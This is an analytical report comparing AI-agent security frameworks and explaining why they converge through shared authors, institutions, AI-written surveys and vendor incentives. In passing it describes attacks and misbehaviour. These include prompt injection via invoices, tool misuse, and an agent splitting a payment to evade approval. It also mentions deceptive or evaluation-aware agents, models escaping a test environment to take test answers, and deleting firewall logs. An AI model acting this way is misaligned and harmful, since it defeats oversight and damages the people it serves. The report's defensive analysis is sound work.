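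The inherited concepts don't all fail in the same place, and some of them work well for agents.

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst diagrams how data moves through a system and asks where each threat could occur. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, object that STRIDE treats the architecture as static. They say that PASTA, an attacker-centred method, similarly assumes fixed data flows and attackers whose goals are known in advance.

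STRIDE still covers much of what can happen to the invoice agent. A forged supplier email is spoofing, and a false account number in the notes is tampering. The split payment is harder to classify, because the agent used its own identity, altered no record and stayed within its limit. The clerk's approval is a boundary on the analyst's diagram, but the two payments of €9,000 did not require it.

The experiments by Zambare and colleagues also support STRIDE more than their argument does. They built an agent that monitors a computer network, analysed it with MAESTRO and confirmed two attacks. One replayed old traffic until the agent slowed down, and the other altered the log file that the agent used as memory. STRIDE already has categories for both, denial of service and tampering, though MAESTRO may have helped the researchers find where in the agent to look.

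ATT&CK, like ATLAS, describes the steps of an adversary with an objective. It suits a fraudster who gains a foothold through an invoice and then steals bank details, but it suits cascading failures only when someone starts them. In a scenario from Sotiropoulos, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, other agents trust the alert, and together they shut down parts of the company's network. He says the cause could be an alert injected by an attacker or a hallucination, an error the model made by itself. The outage is the same in both cases, but a catalogue of adversary techniques does not cover the second, because no adversary is involved.

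Zero trust means checking every request, including those from inside the network. It can stop an impostor agent that joins a group by copying another agent's description. But it works only if harmful requests come from the wrong party or lack permission. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's Copilot leaked data using the victim's own permissions. Sotiropoulos concludes that zero trust "still matters but alone is not enough", and adds content checks, usage monitoring and separation of duties.

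Least privilege carries over best because it doesn't depend on an adversary. The €10,000 cap limits what the invoice agent can lose in one payment, whether a fraudster has deceived it or it has misunderstood its task. But someone must decide beforehand which permissions the task needs, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Sotiropoulos describes an agent whose tool accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker's wording leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent needed permission to delete records, so removing unnecessary permissions would not have helped.

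OWASP's description of agents that go wrong without an attacker gives some support to the ancestry prediction. Sotiropoulos calls rogue agents "autonomous insider threats" and tells defenders to treat unusual behaviour as they would an insider threat, a term security teams have long used for disloyal or careless employees. But a shared background evidently doesn't guarantee a shared category, since only two of the five other frameworks directly match OWASP's entry for running unauthorised code, one of the oldest concerns in computer security.

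### DiMaggio and Powell's account

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They argued that organisations compete for legitimacy as well as customers, and that becoming more similar need not make them more effective. They called the process institutional isomorphism and identified three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what works to copy others that seem successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next.

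The theory predicts that frameworks will be most alike where their publishers depend on one another or share staff and advisers, and where nobody knows what works. If publishers instead discovered the same practices independently, their frameworks should agree most where the evidence is best.

Procurement is the clearest example of coercive pressure. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the US Department of Defense plans mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. Congress directed the department to draw these requirements from existing reference documents to the "maximum extent feasible". A new framework that differs greatly from the existing ones would therefore start at a disadvantage. A clause proposed for federal civilian contracts would require AI contractors to keep logs and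 other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. Suppliers subject to that clause would need similar logging whether or not they considered it useful.

The prospect of audits and lawsuits has a similar effect. Crowell & Moring advise that using OWASP's agent list and ATLAS before deployment may help a company create a "defensible record" that it considered the risks. For that purpose, a widely recognised list is better than an obscure one, even if the latter suits the company's agents better. In May 2026, however, the defence requirements were still only planned and the contract clause was only proposed. These pressures also directly affect the companies that use frameworks, but only indirectly affect the people who write them.

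The Five Eyes guidance fits the description of copying under uncertainty. ASD's ACSC and its partners told organisations to expect unexpected behaviour until security standards and evaluation methods mature. They recommended OWASP and ATLAS despite doubts about how well either covers agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft also cites OWASP's agent taxonomy and that NVIDIA refers heavily to OWASP's threat-modelling guide. Such copying can be sensible, because an agency that needs to issue advice this year may do better to recommend an imperfect list than to spend two years writing its own.

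The wide agreement on input filtering, which is only partly effective, gives the theory some support. But filtering is relatively cheap and stops some attacks, which could explain its popularity without institutional pressure.

Beckert (2010) observes that sociologists have concentrated more on how organisations become similar than on how they diverge. Pressure towards similarity doesn't explain why frameworks also differ, for example on what an agent's identity should depend on and on whether human approval is a safeguard or a weakness.

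### Shared authors and reviewers

Normative pressure is the easiest of the three to document because OWASP names the people involved. The table traces six of them from OWASP's agent list to other frameworks. It draws on Sotiropoulos's slides and, for Lambros, on the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* and Cyber Security News.

| Person | Employer | Role in OWASP's agent list | Other frameworks |
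|---|---|---|---|
| John Sotiropoulos | DeepCyber.AI | Chair | Founding co-lead of OWASP's LLM list; author of the guide to implementing the UK government's AI security code |
| Rock Lambros | Zenity | Core team | Co-lead of OWASP's 2026 LLM list |
| Michael Bargury | Zenity | Reviewer | Co-lead of OWASP's vulnerability scoring system for AI; his company worked on ATLAS |
| Apostol Vassilev | NIST | Reviewer | Co-author of NIST's AI 100-2 attack taxonomy |
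| Hyrum Anderson | Cisco | Reviewer | Co-author of AI 100-2; his company publishes its own framework |
| Matt Saner | Amazon Web Services | Reviewer | Board member of the Coalition for Secure AI |

Sotiropoulos has the widest reach. His UK guide is now part of a standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation, and he also represents OWASP in a NIST consortium on AI safety. If OWASP's lists, the UK guide and the ETSI standard describe a risk in similar terms, his involvement in all three is an obvious possible reason.

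The institutions behind the frameworks also overlap. OWASP consulted several bodies on its agent list, including NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (which publishes MAESTRO) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (which co-signed the Five Eyes guidance five months later). OWASP therefore had a link to four of the five frameworks in the crosswalk, through consultation, a reviewer or a reviewer's company.

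The fifth, MCP-38, has as many direct matches with the OWASP list as MAESTRO and one more than ATLAS, although no one from its authors' company is among OWASP's named reviewers. If personal contact were the main cause of similarity, MCP-38 should have fewer matches. But Shen and colleagues compared their threats with existing frameworks, and they could have picked up categories by reading, without meeting the people who proposed them.

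Shared reviewers are not proof of groupthink, because experts who work on several frameworks can carry corrections between them as easily as mistakes. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) says more than 100 people contributed to the agent list, and its reviewers also included researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI and data science. To tell whether reviewers passed on corrections or mistakes, one would need to see what they asked OWASP to change. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention thousands of comments but quote only one, in which an unnamed national cybersecurity agency called a draft "another phenomenal document".

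### The order in which categories appeared

Dates are stronger evidence of where the categories came from than similarities between frameworks. For agents, the categories often came before the incidents, which suggests that the incidents did not produce them. MAESTRO already included goal manipulation and tool misuse in February 2025. OWASP illustrates goal hijacking with EchoLeak, which became public that June, and tool misuse with the compromise of Amazon's coding assistant Q, which followed in July.

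Experiments did come first. In 2023, researchers showed that text planted in web pages and documents could take control of applications built on language models. The prediction therefore holds for goal hijacking if demonstrations count as evidence alongside incidents. Authors can also discover a risk by studying how a system works, as Shen and colleagues did with the MCP specification. If an incident later confirms a category found this way, the authors deserve credit. But people examining a specification look for the kinds of weakness they already know, so independent discovery and common ancestry are hard to separate here.

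OWASP included excessive agency on its LLM list before most of the evidence for it existed, and before publishing anything specifically about agents. It later raised the category to third place because companies were deploying agents and incidents had accumulated.

The ranking of misinformation is the best evidence for common ancestry. Misinformation has no close counterpart in conventional security and usually needs no attacker, so people trained to think about intruders might underrate it. OWASP's voters ranked it near the bottom of their list, although it was near the top by number of incidents. Invicti offers a different explanation, that teams still judge the risk by how people used chatbots and overlook agents that turn a wrong answer into a wrong action. The incident count may also be inflated, since a database of AI harms will contain many false statements by chatbots. The voters'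 background also did not keep misinformation off the list altogether, since it was already there before OWASP had any incident data to weigh.

If institutional pressure drives convergence, categories should spread outward from the best-connected publishers. This happened by design within OWASP, where Sotiropoulos and colleagues revised the February 2025 taxonomy to match the agent list and released the two together, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right. The prediction holds less well outside OWASP, since the Five Eyes agencies kept their own five groups. Institutional pressure seems to explain why everyone refers to the same few frameworks better than it explains what is in them. The categories themselves more likely come from experiments and inherited security concepts. Incidents have so far affected how the categories are ranked more than which ones are included.

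### The benefits of a common vocabulary

Agreement among frameworks saves work, whatever produced it. Connecting every pair among ten frameworks with separate vocabularies takes 45 crosswalks. Mapping nine of them to the tenth takes only nine, although some meaning is lost whenever a category goes through two translations. OWASP's 2026 LLM list moves in this direction. According to Invicti, it replaces the links in individual entries with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks. The appendix states which version of each framework it uses, so readers can tell when a later revision by MITRE or NIST may have made a mapping outdated.

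Common categories also let people compare incidents. Claw Times reports that OWASP reviewed eight major incidents from the first months of 2026 and mapped each to both its LLM list and its agent list. One was a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance. An investigator who sees the same category in several cases can look for a common weakness, which would be harder if each victim described the attack in its own terms.

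The larger incident study depended even more on common categories. OWASP excluded 1,075 of its 7,714 records because they lacked enough detail to classify, and standard reporting fields would probably have saved some of them. Classifiers sorted the rest into the same categories that practitioners had voted on, so OWASP could see that voters worried far less about misinformation than the recorded incidents seemed to warrant.

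## Citation and copying among framework papers

A shared vocabulary also makes it easier to write another framework. An author can start from OWASP, ATLAS, NIST or MAESTRO, point out a gap, and propose a new taxonomy or layered design that fills it. This approach makes authors read earlier work, but each new paper takes many of its categories from its predecessors. A reader who finds the same risk in ten papers may therefore think ten teams discovered it independently.

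### The gap claim

Four papers discussed earlier follow this plan, with some variations.

| Paper | Starting point | Claimed gap | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues (Cisco) | ATLAS, NIST, OWASP | Each covers only part of AI security and safety | Taxonomy of 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques |
| Zambare and colleagues | STRIDE, PASTA, MAESTRO | STRIDE and PASTA assume a fixed architecture or fixed data flows | MAESTRO analysis of a network-monitoring agent, with two attacks |
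| Shen and colleagues (MCP-38) | Existing frameworks, including OWASP's agent list | Broad labels hide attacks that need different remedies | 38 threats in five groups |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 16 existing frameworks | Most inherit assumptions from conventional software | 193 threats in nine groups, with scores for each framework |

The four gaps need different kinds of evidence. Readers can check Cisco's by comparing ATLAS, NIST and OWASP entry by entry. Shen and colleagues' complaint about broad labels depends on whether attacks with the same label need different defences. The hidden text on an invoice and the misleading description of a payment tool suggest they do.

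Zambare et al. and Nguyen et al. go further, claiming that older methods assume things that are false of agents. A good test would give two security teams the same invoice agent, one using STRIDE and the other MAESTRO, and compare the attacks they found. Zambare et al. did attack a working agent, but STRIDE had a category for both attacks. Their paper is still more useful than another list in one respect, because applying MAESTRO gave some evidence that people other than its designers can use it.

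Gaps in coverage are the easiest to claim because the same people choose the topics, score earlier frameworks on them, and then present a framework that covers them. Cisco's perfect score in its own comparison and the low scores that Nguyen and colleagues gave existing frameworks may both reflect this choice of topics. Such claims can still be true. ATLAS, for example, did lack an entry for messages between agents in the autumn of 2025. The claims would be more convincing if someone with no framework to publish chose the threats, or if the threats came from incidents that happened after all the frameworks were published.

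Claims about gaps in other frameworks also go out of date quickly. ASD's ACSC and its partners warned that ATLAS and OWASP's LLM list may miss attacks unique to agents, but the warning was partly outdated when it appeared. OWASP had published a separate list for agents about five months earlier, and the agencies included it in their own further reading. ATLAS had also added techniques for attacking agents. A reader who saw only the warning could wrongly conclude that OWASP had published nothing on agents.

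The agencies responded to the gap by asking governments, AI developers and industry to pool threat data and build shared taxonomies. The document containing this request sorts the risks into five new groups.

An author who finds a missing threat can also submit it to an existing catalogue, much as Zenity did with ATLAS. Users then get the new entries without another crosswalk. But the author loses control over the definitions, and the contribution is less visible than a framework with its own name. An academic can list such a framework as a publication, and a vendor can promote it. A separate taxonomy is easier to justify when the existing catalogue has no place for the threat. ATLAS, for example, has no place for failures that involve no adversary.

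### What one official reading list contains

A framework's references give some idea of which sources it draws on for support. The Five Eyes guidance lists 31 items of further reading, few enough to sort by hand.

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Guidance and topic pages from the six authoring agencies | 20 |
| Other government documents and legislation | 4 |
| Documents and pages from the standards bodies NIST and ETSI | 4 |
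| ATLAS and the two OWASP lists | 3 |
| Academic surveys | 0 |
| Attack experiments | 0 |
| Research on misaligned agents | 0 |

Only one of the 31 titles, OWASP's agent list, mentions agents. Sotiropoulos helped lead or write three of the 11 entries from outside the agencies: the two OWASP lists and the guide to the UK government's AI security code.

The agencies evidently relied on research they did not list. They state that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception and that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, but cite nothing for either statement. Readers can't find out from the guidance which systems did this or how often. Their list includes four entries on supply chains or inventories of software components. In the main text, the only academic work the agencies recommend is material from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on system-theoretic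 analysis, a general method for finding hazards that arise from interactions between components.

This tally covers one unusual document. Government agencies naturally point readers to their own guidance, and the tally counts a list of further reading rather than a bibliography. Academic papers probably cite more experiments, because reviewers expect it. Shen and colleagues, for example, kept only threats with a documented attack, so they had to consult reports of attacks as well as other frameworks.

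Repeating the tally for a dozen academic taxonomy papers would give more evidence about the genre. It would need to record what each citation supports as well as the kind of work cited, because a paper could cite ten attack experiments in its introduction and still take all its categories from OWASP. A paper on stolen credentials might also have good reason to cite no research on misalignment.

### Collaboration between research communities

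Security frameworks could share omissions without any copying if the people who write them rarely work with those who study misaligned AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured a related divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In its account, AI safety focuses on controlling highly capable systems, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, while AI ethics focuses on present harms such as bias.

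Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classified each paper by its balance of safety and ethics keywords, classified authors by their papers, and examined who had written with whom. Within the safety and ethics communities, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same community, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. When they removed the 300 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one community rose to 90.5%, so contact between the communities depends heavily on a few people.

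The separation is less clear-cut than these figures suggest. The author network included only people with at least two papers, and 51% of them had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also write that policy frameworks increasingly mirror the split, but their measurements cover only conference papers.

Roytburg and Miller do not measure the distance between safety and security, which is more relevant to agent frameworks. They describe AI security as a related field that adapts safety concerns to present-day systems, and the conferences in their study include one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. If their keywords put security papers in the safety group, the results would not reveal even a wide gap between security specialists and misalignment researchers.

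Co-authorship also shows little about copying. Roytburg and Miller preferred it to citations because citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence. That choice makes sense for measuring collaboration, but people can take categories from a framework without meeting anyone who wrote it, as Shen and colleagues may have done.

### The growth in survey papers

Framework papers are part of a larger increase in papers that organise existing work, many of them posted on the preprint site arXiv. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan et al., 2025) compares the increase to a distributed denial-of-service attack. Its search of arXiv's computer science section for titles containing words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" found 10,063 papers from 2020 to 2024. The number grew every year, and growth sped up around 2022 and 2023.

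Lin and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration to ChatGPT and similar tools. An AI-text detector gave later surveys higher scores. The number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with at most one collaborator also rose. Lin and colleagues also saw more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, the subject of MCP-38, appear in about a month.

The timing fits their explanation, but AI research also expanded over those years, which gave people more to survey. AI-text detectors also make mistakes. The counts end in 2024, before most agent frameworks appeared, and the search terms would miss a paper whose title called its contribution a "framework".

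AI-assisted writing could make papers alike. Lin and colleagues found that many suspect surveys copied existing classifications, sometimes from Wikipedia. Several surveys of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition model, divided the subject into similar sections. Among ten surveys on one machine-learning topic, pairs shared an average of 60–70% of their references. Authors who ask similar language models to organise the same subject may get similar categories without reading one another's papers.

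Lin and colleagues acknowledge that shared references do not prove a shared AI source. The figure would be more informative if compared with the overlap among surveys written before ChatGPT. Some overlap is also unavoidable in agent security, since a competent author would be expected to cite OWASP, ATLAS and NIST.

They regard a new taxonomy as one mark of a good survey. That standard works badly for agent security, where new taxonomies are common and a language model can produce another by regrouping and renaming OWASP's categories. *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure* (Nazarovets and Suchikova, 2026) offers a better test, distinguishing descriptive reviews, which summarise a field, from reflexive ones, which interpret it and argue for a direction. Descriptive reviews that follow a template are the easiest for AI to imitate.

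By this test, a paper that only regroups known threats is descriptive, even if its labels are original. Shen and colleagues exercised more judgement when they discarded threats without a documented attack, because doing so committed them to a view about what counts as evidence. Nazarovets and Suchikova also think AI is poor at interpretation, but this claim relies on studies from 2024 and may not hold for current models.

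arXiv tightened its rules on 31 October 2025. Under *Attention Authors*, its announcement, the computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and considered many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv said language models had made papers quick to write, especially papers without new research results. It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

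The rule may not affect framework papers much, because an author who reviews earlier frameworks and then proposes a new one can present the result as original research. Some authors might add a taxonomy to a review to avoid the rule.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and a leftover offer from the model to revise its summary. After the ban, these authors would have to get papers through peer review before posting them on arXiv. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and the peer-review condition depends on the reason for the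 suspension and typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

The ban will be difficult to enforce. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record of more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. It also cites a study, co-written by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, told the magazine that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, he said, other authors would have little reason to stop. Sigurðsson expects detection tools to become outdated quickly because AI tools change and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

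Anyone who looks up an invented reference can easily tell that it is fake, but when a paper misreports a real document, readers will notice only if they open that document.

### Two summaries of the Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes MAESTRO, issued two AI-assisted notes summarising the Five Eyes guidance. Both list five groups of risk, but the fifth is supply chain in the 13 May note and accountability in the 17 May note.

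The correct fifth group in the guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is accountability. It is also the fifth group in the press release from NSA (2026), one of the authoring agencies, and in CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, a news report that the notes cite. The guidance discusses supply-chain problems mainly under structural risks, where third-party components are one of six topics.

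Both notes also put prompt injection at the centre of the behaviour group. The NSA describes that group as goal misalignment, specification gaming, deceptive behaviour and emergent capabilities, and does not mention prompt injection. The term appears five times in the guidance, but only once in the discussion of the five risk groups. That mention is in the last of four subsections on behaviour, alongside jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other attacks.

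The interpretation in the notes had some basis. The agencies illustrate behaviour risks with a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Someone summarising the group from this example could easily conclude that all of it was about malicious instructions, although the other three subsections mostly describe agents that go wrong without them.

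The quotations are harder to excuse. The two notes quote the guidance on prompt injection in different words, and neither quotation appears in the Australian edition. The notes cite the American edition, which could differ, but that seems unlikely because the agencies issued the text jointly.

Scholars tracing how manuscripts descend from one another look especially for shared mistakes. Two scribes who copy a text correctly will agree whether or not they saw each other's work, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Similarly, the notes' correct statements don't show where they came from, but their shared emphasis on prompt injection suggests a common cause. The NSA release can't be the source of that emphasis. CyberScoop does discuss prompt injection and adds that some companies admit the problem may never be solved, but only after describing the five groups, not as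 part of one.

The later note may have reused material from the earlier one, or an AI tool may have merged CyberScoop's separate paragraph into the behaviour group both times. The tool may also have filled in what security documents usually contain. The mistakes fit this last explanation, because in both cases a familiar category replaced one that is less common in the guidance. OWASP's agent list has an entry for supply chain but not for accountability, and its LLM list ranks prompt injection first but has no entry for deceptive agents. Two notes from one publisher are very little evidence, but it is easy to test this explanation by asking several models to summarise frameworks with unusual categories and counting which categories disappear.

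If AI-assisted summaries tend to make this mistake, they would make frameworks look more alike than they are. Authors who relied on the summaries would then repeat the false agreement in new frameworks and miss differences that might have led them to reconsider their own categories.

People make similar mistakes without AI, or at least without disclosing its use. The NSA release lists five main areas of good practice, including third-party components, while the Australian edition lists four and covers those components under development. According to CyberScoop's subheading, the agencies warn that "most organizations" give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control, but the guidance says only that organisations often grant permissions too broadly during design. In a journal article about the quality of review articles, Nazarovets and Suchikova date arXiv's rule to late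 2024, about a year too early.

Such slips matter when someone uses a summary in place of the original. If the manufacturer wrote its procurement questionnaire from the 13 May note, it would ask the supplier of its invoice agent about third-party components, but it might not ask whether anyone can tell from the logs which of several agents approved a payment. The guidance lists all five groups in its table of contents, so checking the note would have taken about a minute.

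## Vendor incentives

Many of the companies that help write AI security frameworks also sell products for the risks those frameworks describe. This suggests a commercial explanation for convergence. Vendors that write or fund the frameworks earn more when a listed risk matches something they sell, so the frameworks may come to favour risks that a product can address. Public documents clearly show that vendors take part and use the lists to sell their products, but there is much less evidence that their interests change what the lists contain.

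### Sponsorship and authorship

The OWASP GenAI Security Project launched its sponsorship programme in November 2024 with eleven sponsors, all security companies, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Lakera (OWASP, 2024). According to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment*, Gold sponsorship costs $22,500 to $35,000 a year and Silver $7,500 to $15,000, depending on the sponsor's size. Sponsors get joint webinars, badges for their own publications, and their logo in every document the project produces. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* states that sponsorship "does not impact project governance" and that the money pays for operations, outreach and research.

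$35,000 is a small sum for a large security company, and nothing public suggests that it buys a category on a list. Staff time probably brings more influence. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam. Keren Katz, who co-leads the agent list, is a manager of AI security at Tenable, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project. Both companies sell security software. Rock Lambros was running his own company when the agent list came out in December 2025. By May 2026 he was Zenity's director of AI standards and governance, so Zenity evidently considers standards work worth paying for.

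The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project, connects money and authorship more openly. OWASP lists taking part in developing global guidelines, standards and regulations as one benefit of sponsoring the Exchange. People who don't pay may also be able to take part, but advertising this to sponsors suggests that sponsorship can buy influence.

OWASP (2026) reports that larger security companies had bought five former sponsors of its GenAI project, including Lakera and Pangea, and presents this as a sign of how far the project's frameworks have shaped the AI security market. The project can also gain a small amount of money from such deals. If a company with more than 1,000 employees buys a start-up that pays $22,500 a year for Gold sponsorship, the annual fee rises to $35,000.

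### The solutions directory

OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* is a directory of 238 commercial and 40 open-source products, which readers can sort by the categories in OWASP's top-ten lists. OWASP says the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. Vendors submit their own entries, which OWASP reviews for accuracy, and it rejects descriptions that mention competitors.

Scott Clinton, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that readers of the first LLM list wanted to know whether any tools addressed the risks. The directory helps them find out. He also called the guide behind it "free of vendor bias", which is harder to accept because the guide relies on vendor submissions. Some generous claims have passed the accuracy review. OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, an older view of the directory, tags MITRE ATLAS as covering all ten LLM risks, although ATLAS is a catalogue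 that can help a security team recognise an attack but can't block it.

### The Agent Control Standard

The OWASP GenAI Security Project did not name the donor when it announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard in September 2026, but the standard's own launch announcement from May leaves little doubt that Zenity was behind it. According to the announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity co-created the standard, he and Lambros were coordinating the work, and the press contact was Zenity's.

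The standard defines hooks, which are points where an agent pauses so that separate software can check its next action. Hooks occur when the agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The software then allows, denies or modifies the action. The standard also covers records of what agents do and inventories of their components.

The manufacturer could use a hook on the payment tool to require a clerk's approval whenever payments on a single invoice total more than €10,000. This would stop the agent from paying €18,000 in two instalments without approval, but only if someone had written the rule, because the standard provides a place for checks and leaves the choice of rules to the user.

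The launch announcement argues that existing governance frameworks agree on the need for visibility, intervention and auditable controls but don't specify how to implement them. It uses this agreement as a reason to adopt a standard that would make products like Zenity's easier to connect. Zenity makes a similar appeal in a post about joining the Coalition for Secure AI, asking security chiefs whether they are designing around "ad-hoc vendor guidance" or the open specifications on which the largest technology companies are converging.

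None of this makes the standard bad. Its licence lets anyone use it, including Zenity's competitors, one of which helped write it. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* argues that without a shared standard, each vendor builds controls into its own product, and they don't carry over when an agent moves to another system. Common hooks could let the manufacturer replace one vendor's checking software with another's without rebuilding the invoice agent. That would benefit buyers, though Zenity might lose customers.

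### The SAFE guidelines

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group founded in July 2026, has drafted a document that fits the commercial explanation less well. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of incidents involving AI agents and look for recurring failures. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Hugging Face had been affected by such an incident that summer, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and took test answers from its servers.

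Under the draft, members would report any case in which an AI system enters a third party's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the deadlines as four business days for a confidential first report, 30 days for a preliminary public report where appropriate, and 90 days for an update on repairs.

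The reporting duty applies regardless of the intent behind an event, even if the environment was believed to be simulated. SAFE would therefore cover a misaligned agent as well as one under an attacker's control. Reporting its own failures also burdens a company, and the draft gives no formal legal protection to companies that do so. This suggests that the vendors behind the draft were not motivated only by sales.

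They do have related products to sell, though. Members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence, which requires good logging. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, is the agent's "flight recorder". NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* presents the proposal alongside Nvidia's own research harness and a long list of members' tools. Many of these tools are open source, but they can still bring customers to a company's other products.

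The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a plan for independent governance in which no single vendor would control the findings. In August the plan was still a request for comments. The main test of that independence will come when an incident report implicates a large member's product and SAFE has to decide what to recommend.

### Certificates

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, earns money from frameworks by selling proof that people and companies have followed them. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes several levels of assurance, all based on the alliance's matrix of AI controls. At the lowest level, a company fills in a questionnaire about its service, with no outside audit. At a higher level, it adds the matrix to an existing ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

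An automated check sits between the two. An AI system scores the questionnaire, and companies that pass receive a badge. The check costs $595 but is free for corporate members. The Cloud Security Alliance allows up to ten scoring attempts within a year and gives detailed feedback after them. A company could use the feedback to improve its service or only its answers. The Cloud Security Alliance also sells individuals a course and exam in AI safety for $795.

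Unlike a product vendor, a certifier gains from any control that a company can document, whether or not anyone sells a tool for it. A company can easily document that it has a written approval procedure for the invoice agent, but it is much harder to document whether the agent would find a way around it. A certifier therefore has reason to prefer asking whether the procedure exists.

### Vendor-sponsored surveys

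Security vendors also pay for surveys that measure how much help companies need with AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance has run at least four, for Strata Identity, Token Security, Aembit and Zenity.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | Identity management | 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents |
| Token Security | Identity security for agents | 82% had unknown agents in their systems |
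| Aembit | Identity and access management | 68% could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's |
| Zenity | Security and governance for agents | 53% had agents exceed their permissions; 47% had an agent incident in the past year |

The results resemble the sponsors' sales pitches. Token Security paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire. Its chief executive concluded that "legacy controls don't work" and that agents need permissions tied to their purpose. After presenting its findings, Strata Identity asks whether the reader's "identity infrastructure" can support agents securely.

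The answers may still be accurate. Sponsors influence surveys mainly by choosing the questions, and a survey about identity will find identity problems. These headline figures don't compare identity with misinformation or any other risk, so they can't show which risk a framework should rank higher. OWASP's incident count did allow that comparison, despite its gaps.

If two-thirds of organisations can't tell an agent's actions from an employee's, many of them will also have trouble knowing whether an agent exceeded its permissions. Zenity's figures could then be too low, because companies missed incidents, or too high, because they blamed agents for what people did. The two surveys used different samples, so the comparison is loose, but it is a good reason not to quote 53% as a measured failure rate.

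### From risk list to product page

Vendors use the frameworks to tell customers what their products cover, and some do so in OWASP's own publicity. In the launch material for the agent list, the security company HUMAN said several of the listed risks were threats it "has been preparing the industry for", and then named its product. Fujitsu told OWASP that it uses the project's mappings to develop its scanners for agents and language models.

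Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage*, one of the more candid product pages, states for each OWASP category what the product does while the agent runs, what it finds when it assesses the agent's configuration, and what the customer must do. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* gives general advice on each category, followed by a box on how the company helps. Both list at least one product feature for each of the ten agent categories. The table compares them on the four categories where the frameworks agree least about failures between agents, or between agents and people.

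| OWASP category | Lakera's product | Lakera's customer | Palo Alto Networks' product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Screens messages that pass through its interface | Authenticates the channels | Scans tool descriptions, enforces encryption rules |
| Cascading Failures | Detects dangerous deviations, limits tools | Isolates agents, adds circuit breakers | Blocks harmful outputs, limits access |
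| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Moderates content, filters prompts | Provides human oversight | Filters instructions that exploit trust |
| Rogue Agents | Detects deviations, limits tools, finds unmanaged agents | Governs and retires agents | Detects malicious code and servers, limits data loss |

Lakera assigns the customer part of the work in all ten categories, often the harder part. The customer has to provide the sandbox for agents that run unexpected code. For misplaced trust, the product moderates content and the customer supplies the human oversight. Moderation can miss a wrong justification for a payment because nothing in the wording is objectionable. Lakera also acknowledges that it addresses communication between agents only indirectly.

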